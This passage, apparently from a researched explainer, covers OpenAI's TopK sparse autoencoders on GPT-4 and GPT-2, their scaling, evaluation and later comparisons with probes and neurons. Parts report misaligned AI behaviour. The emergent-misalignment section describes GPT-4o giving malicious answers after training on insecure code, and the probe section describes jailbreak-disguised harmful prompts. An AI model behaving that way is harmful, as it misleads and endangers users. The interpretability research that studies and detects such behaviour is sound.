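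The remaining 0.20 does not depend on *n*, so adding latents does not reduce it. Allowing more latents to be active lowers it slightly, to about 0.18 with *k* = 128. The first part also falls faster as *n* grows when *k* is larger, and a million latents with *k* = 128 should reach 0.28. But a reconstruction that uses more latents is less sparse, and the law stops holding once *k* approaches the number of dimensions in the vector, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

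The researchers had not expected the error to have a floor, because an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct any vector perfectly. They included one because the formulas fitted the data much better with it. They tentatively suggested that some of a model's activity has little or no structure, like random noise, so an autoencoder can hardly compress it. To test how noise behaves, they trained autoencoders on random vectors with 768 dimensions. The error fell as *n*<sup>−0.04</sup>, compared with about *n*<sup>−0.26</sup> for real activations from GPT-2 small. At the rate for random vectors, halving the error would take about 33 million times as many latents, so a component made of noise would look like a floor in any practical experiment. The result makes the explanation plausible, but the researchers said they did not fully understand the floor. The missing part could also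 contain structure that this kind of autoencoder cannot represent.

With *k* fixed at 32, autoencoders trained on larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. OpenAI estimated that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might require billions or trillions of features.

### TopK compared with other designs

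By mid-2024 other researchers had proposed other ways to address shrinkage. Gated autoencoders determine whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. ProLU, which is essentially the same as JumpReLU, gives each latent a threshold, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged.

In OpenAI's comparison, TopK reconstructed vectors better than ReLU with the L1 penalty and better than ProLU at the same number of active latents, and about as well as Gated. Its advantage over ReLU grew with the size of the autoencoder. When the researchers put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 small and measured how well the model predicted text, TopK did best. Their runs on GPT-4 gave similar results, though they were less confident in those.

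*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) later independently confirmed TopK's advantage over the L1 penalty. In autoencoders trained on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, TopK reduced the number of active latents from around 150 to 50 with no loss in reconstruction quality.

### Repairing the fixed k

TopK uses exactly *k* latents on every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. In the toy example, it dropped the "possessive pronouns" latent from "its", although that latent's value was well above zero. At "The", where the model has almost no context yet, it would still use two latents. Gao and colleagues listed this fixed count first among the limitations and wrote that they would ideally fix only the average number across tokens.

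The first version of Gao and colleagues' paper included a related result that they left out of the conference version. They changed *k* in autoencoders that were already trained. Allowing slightly more latents than in training improved the reconstruction, but allowing many more made it substantially worse, as though the autoencoder had overfitted to its *k*. Training with two values of *k* at once mostly solved this, but slightly reduced accuracy at the original value.

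Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, held only the average number of latents constant. Their method pools the values from a batch of tokens and keeps the largest, with an average of *k* per token. Suppose the batch consists of "its", with the values in the table, and "The", whose two largest values are 0.4 and 0.2. With *k* = 2, BatchTopK keeps the four largest values (2.1, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4), so "its" gets three latents and "The" gets one.

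After training, BatchTopK switches to a single threshold, estimated from the smallest values it kept, so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in the batch. Some tokens used one latent and others more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. It also outperformed JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, but on Gemma it usually degraded the model's predictions more than JumpReLU did, despite its lower reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether the latents were easier to interpret.

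Zhengfu He and colleagues similarly replaced TopK with a threshold in the Llama Scope autoencoders after training. They noted that this has another advantage, since a threshold is applied to each latent separately, whereas TopK can make a latent inactive just because others are stronger.

### What OpenAI released and who used it

In June 2024 OpenAI published its training code under the permissive MIT license, along with a new set of TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 small. The release notes, *Sparse autoencoders*, list five places in each layer where the autoencoders apply, including the residual stream and the output of attention. OpenAI did not release the GPT-4 autoencoder, so outsiders cannot run new text through it or repeat the GPT-4 experiments. They can only look at its latents in a web viewer, which shows the texts that activate each one.

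Neuronpedia added both GPT-2 releases, and its *GPT2-Small* page still listed them in November 2026. The training recipe was adopted more widely than the autoencoders. SAELens, an open-source training library, offers TopK alongside the standard, Gated and JumpReLU designs, according to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*. Llama Scope used a modified version of the recipe to train 256 autoencoders covering every layer of its model. It omitted AuxK because dead latents were rarely a problem at its smaller sizes.

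He and colleagues compared their collection with the other large ones of 2024:

| | Subject model | Layers covered | Latents per autoencoder | Activation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Claude 3 Sonnet | the middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | ReLU |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | one layer, five-sixths through | 128,000, 1 million and 16 million | TopK |
| Google, Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | every layer | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
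| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | every layer | 32,000 and 128,000 | TopK |

No single design has become standard since then. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers now use the L1 version mainly as a baseline. It recommends TopK when computing power is limited, because TopK needs little tuning, and says JumpReLU gives the best reconstruction when there is time to tune it. Google stayed with JumpReLU for its next collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

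BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, has become a common choice for new experiments. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it throughout, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared four designs, including two versions of BatchTopK but not the original TopK. The original is still used in Qwen-Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which keeps *k* fixed, according to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026). All of these variants still require choosing *k* or an equivalent setting, and *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) describes the best choice of *k* as an open problem.

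Some newer designs address a different problem that gets worse as autoencoders grow. With more latents, training tends to split a general concept into narrower ones, and the general latent may disappear or stop activating where it should. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains several autoencoders of increasing size at once, each nested inside the next, so that the smallest must keep the general concepts. Gemma Scope 2 adopted a version of this method. The method also reflects a change in priorities since OpenAI's paper. Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably make an autoencoder more useful.

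## Whether the autoencoder's features explain the model

An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations accurately without finding anything meaningful in them. In the extreme case that Gao and colleagues described, an autoencoder with unlimited latents but only one active on each token (*k* = 1) could assign a separate latent to every vector. The vectors at "its" in "The river burst its" and "The dam burst its" would then have separate latents, with nothing to connect them.

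The researchers therefore evaluated their autoencoders in several other ways, some of them on GPT-4 and some only on GPT-2 small.

### How much of GPT-4 survives

The first test runs the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real residual stream at one layer, and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Earlier researchers had expressed the result as a percentage:

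$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

Each *L* is the model's prediction loss, where lower is better. *L*<sub>zero</sub> is the loss after setting the whole vector to zero. By this measure, the 16-million-latent autoencoder scored 98.2%.

The comparison with zeroing makes that score look better than it is. Zeroing the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 erases what the model has computed about the text so far, which makes its predictions terrible. To use invented figures, if GPT-4's normal loss were 2.0 and zeroing raised it to 12.0, a fidelity of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18. That increase of 0.18 is small next to 10, but lowering a language model's loss by 0.18 can take a great deal of computing power.

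Gao and colleagues preferred to express the loss as the pretraining compute needed to train a model that matches it. With the autoencoder in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Both numbers describe the same gap, but the compute figure is more useful to an alignment team, because the abilities that GPT-4 has and the smaller training run would not produce are presumably among those the team most wants to examine. The figure does not mean that the autoencoder explains a tenth of GPT-4. It also applies to a single layer, and replacing other layers would presumably widen the gap.

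This test has nothing to do with whether people can understand the latents. The autoencoder with *k* = 1 would pass it perfectly.

### Testing the latents

If a model uses a concept, a good autoencoder should have a latent for it. Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a text is in French, whether a named person is a journalist and whether a passage contains the phrase "living room". For each task they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer:

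$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\right]$$

Here *y* is the correct answer (1 or 0), *z*<sub>i</sub> is the value of latent *i* before TopK is applied, and *σ* turns the weighted value into a probability. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693. The best single channels (individual numbers in the vector) of GPT-4's residual stream averaged 0.600. The autoencoders had lower losses, which kept falling during training even though nobody had trained them on the tasks. In the largest autoencoder, the relevant latents began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens.

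The researchers warned that this test depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural. The baseline was also easy to beat, since there is little reason to expect one channel of the residual stream to represent a whole concept.

The next test was meant to catch explanations that are too broad, which the 2023 score had mostly failed to penalize. Using GPT-4 as the simulator for this was too expensive, so the group used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), a program that writes explanations as short token patterns. If a latent activates on "Please don't stop", N2G removes tokens from the front as long as the latent keeps at least half its activation, which might leave "don't stop". It then replaces the remaining tokens with padding one at a time, and if replacing a token makes no difference to the activation, that token becomes a wildcard.

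On GPT-2 small, N2G patterns for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall (the share of a latent's activations that its pattern catches) of patterns for latents trained with the L1 penalty, but slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues then replaced every latent's activation with the value its pattern predicted and ran the model. In the best case, the model predicted tokens better than a bigram model, a weak baseline that predicts each token from the one before it. Most of what the autoencoder had captured remained unexplained. Some of this failure is due to N2G's limits, because a latent for sarcasm could be meaningful and still match no short pattern.

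The last test looked at effects. One GPT-2 latent is active on text inside quotation marks and makes the closing mark more likely, so removing it should change the scores of a few tokens and leave the rest alone. The researchers removed latents one at a time and recorded the change in the score of every vocabulary token over 16 positions. They measured how concentrated the changes were with

$$\frac{1}{VT}\left(\frac{\lVert d\rVert_1}{\lVert d\rVert_2}\right)^2$$

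where *d* is the list of changes, *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *T* is 16. If removing a latent changed a tenth of the scores equally and the others not at all, the result would be 10%.

The latents scored 10–14%, compared with 60% for channels of the residual stream and about 64% for random numbers. The latents therefore have more specific effects than the channels do. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a score of 10% is still equivalent to affecting some 5,000 tokens at each position.

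Autoencoders with more latents generally did better on all these tests. Increasing *k*, the number of latents active at once, improved results on the classification tasks and made the latents' effects more concentrated, but it also made the latents harder to describe with token patterns. At *k* = 512, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's vectors, many latents were active much of the time and these trends no longer held.

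### What the latents looked like

In its announcement, OpenAI showed a GPT-4 feature for things being flawed, especially people. The examples included a parent's admission that not every day is wonderful, a complaint that every software system "has warts", and a passage on the corruption of churches. Other GPT-4 features responded to the same concept in several languages, or to technical subjects such as algebraic rings.

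The group found some safety-relevant latents in GPT-2 small by working backward from its predictions, as the Transformer Debugger does. One corresponded to profanity. When the researchers clamped it to negative values, the model swore significantly less, although it still sometimes copied profanity from the prompt. This is better evidence than a list of matching texts because it shows that the latent affects what the model writes. But the result comes from the small model, and the paper gives no figures for the reduction.

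The researchers judged most GPT-2 features interpretable even on randomly chosen activations, but wrote that many of the random activations in GPT-4 were "not yet adequately monosemantic". In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that many features had no clear pattern, that others activated on text unrelated to their usual concept, and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. Knowing the features at one layer would also not explain how the model computes them or what later layers do with them.

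Outsiders could see some of this in the online viewer. Willison found a feature there that responded to text about God's approval, telling your doctor about your prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. Perhaps these all involve reporting to an authority, but it would take more examples to tell. The viewer offered 65,536 features, less than half a percent of the 16 million.

### Reception

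Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* presented the paper as bringing OpenAI closer to solving a mystery. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* gave features for price increases and machine-learning training logs as further examples, and reported that many features were hard to understand.

On the forum LessWrong, where Gao and colleagues posted the paper, a reader asked when researchers would have tools to detect whether a model was scheming. One of the paper's authors replied, with low confidence, that working out the problems with autoencoders would probably take a year or two. The author said that autoencoders might not capture every kind of information efficiently, and that those on the residual stream were not quite right for finding circuits. The author expected that GPT-4 was not doing anything dangerous, and thought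 the main benefit would be learning how such models work at all, provided current models were simple or modular enough to understand.

ICLR later gave Gao and colleagues an oral presentation, which it does for only a small share of the papers it accepts.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Gao and colleagues left open which of their measures, if any, would predict whether an autoencoder was useful. Others tested this with probes, small classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it is a much stronger baseline than the single channels in the 2024 paper.

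Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 classification tasks and ran them mainly on Gemma-2-9B. For each task, a hypothetical practitioner tried several kinds of probe and kept whichever did best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, also offering probes built on 16 or 128 autoencoder latents slightly lowered average performance on new data, although the extra options should have helped or at least done no harm. The practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks.

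The researchers had expected autoencoders to do better in harder conditions, because if latents correspond to concepts, a probe built on them should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data. They tried small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data, and found no average improvement in any of these conditions.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a different language from the one used in training. The autoencoder probe used eight latents. One was for mentions of living rooms, but others were irrelevant, such as one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the probe's AUC by 0.024, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

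Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team, tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with new jailbreaks. An ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. A single latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts, although the team had predicted they would do better. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

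The team also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real vector, and the probes' scores on the new prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. The reconstruction had lost some information about harmful intent, a small example of the kind of loss behind the 10% figure for GPT-4.

After these results, DeepMind's team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, because researchers had so rarely found autoencoders beating a good baseline. The team did not consider its own experiment decisive, since harmful intent may not be one concept inside the model. Smith and colleagues did find one use for autoencoders, which was exposing a flaw in a dataset. A latent for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones suspiciously well, because only the harmless set contained questions. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by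 looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe was most active.

In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues scored more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures, including versions of the downstream-loss and classification tests. Better scores on the usual measures did not reliably bring better practical performance. For instance, Matryoshka autoencoders did slightly worse on those measures but were much better at separating concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about reconstruction in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*.

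*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. That corresponds to a normalized error of 0.29, about what OpenAI's scaling law predicts for a GPT-4 autoencoder with a million latents and *k* = 128. The recovery rate may differ for GPT-4's activations, but the result shows that the problem with reconstruction also arises outside the extreme case of *k* = 1.

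Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder could find a latent for that word. Gao and colleagues compared their latents with residual-stream channels but did not try an autoencoder on an untrained model as a baseline, so some of their N2G results may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything GPT-2 had learned.

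### A success at OpenAI

In June 2024, OpenAI hoped to use the features to monitor and steer its frontier models. The best case for the features came a year later in *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included Tom Dupré la Tour and Dan Mossing. The paper studied a failure in which training GPT-4o on insecure code or bad advice made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

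The researchers ran the same autoencoder on the model before and after this training and looked for latents whose activity had increased. One, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained model's activations reduced them. Its activity also helped predict which models had become misaligned. Further training on a few hundred examples of good behavior was enough to restore the model.

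Nobody could have trained a probe for this beforehand, because nobody knew what to look for. In the DeepMind and Kantamneni experiments, the researchers already had labeled examples of the concept, which gives an ordinary probe the advantage. Smith and colleagues had expected autoencoders to be most useful for exploring mysterious failures. One success does not establish how often the approach will work, or whether a simpler comparison of the two models would have found the same direction.

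### Sparse models and a return to neurons

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the reconstruction problem by training small language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar losses, and people could often follow them step by step.

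These circuits are part of the model itself, so there is no gap like the one between GPT-4 and its reconstruction. But the method requires training a new model, which is less capable than an ordinary one of the same size. The researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They had only preliminary results on explaining an existing model, which was the purpose of the GPT-4 autoencoder.

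Ordinary neurons can be studied without reconstructing the model's activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared them with the Llama Scope autoencoders on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", Llama-3.1-8B should give "does" a higher probability than "do". The researchers kept the neurons that contributed most to this difference and fixed the others at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the difference almost completely, which is about as many as the number of autoencoder latents needed.

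Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's combined output, which requires circuits about 100 times larger than those built from its individual neurons. Arora and colleagues also used a better method to estimate each neuron's contribution. However, agreement in templated sentences is a narrow test, and a small circuit is not necessarily understandable to people.

The 2023 project found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% more have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the models and tools differ and the newer estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures are extensions of a single idea. For example,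 one neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons can look more coherent when researchers examine what the neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on questions about a password-cracking program and on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John. OpenAI acknowledged this weakness in 2023, when it described only what activates a neuron.

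Neurons have so far given practical results similar to those of autoencoders, and they need no additional training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Some of the newer evidence also has familiar weaknesses. Tigges and colleagues report that their descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will be active in a passage. But they compared against random text, so a description that is too broad could still pass, as in the "don't stop" example. In a more demanding test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only for the neuron's strong activations.

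The same researchers found that they could remove the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in a Qwen model with only a 2.9% increase in loss. inneratom-ai objected that the measurement left out a group of neurons that the model uses on every token. Including them raised the share of active neurons kept under the same rule from about 8% to about 18%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed on each token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

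testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the findings apply to models whose architectures are secret. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.
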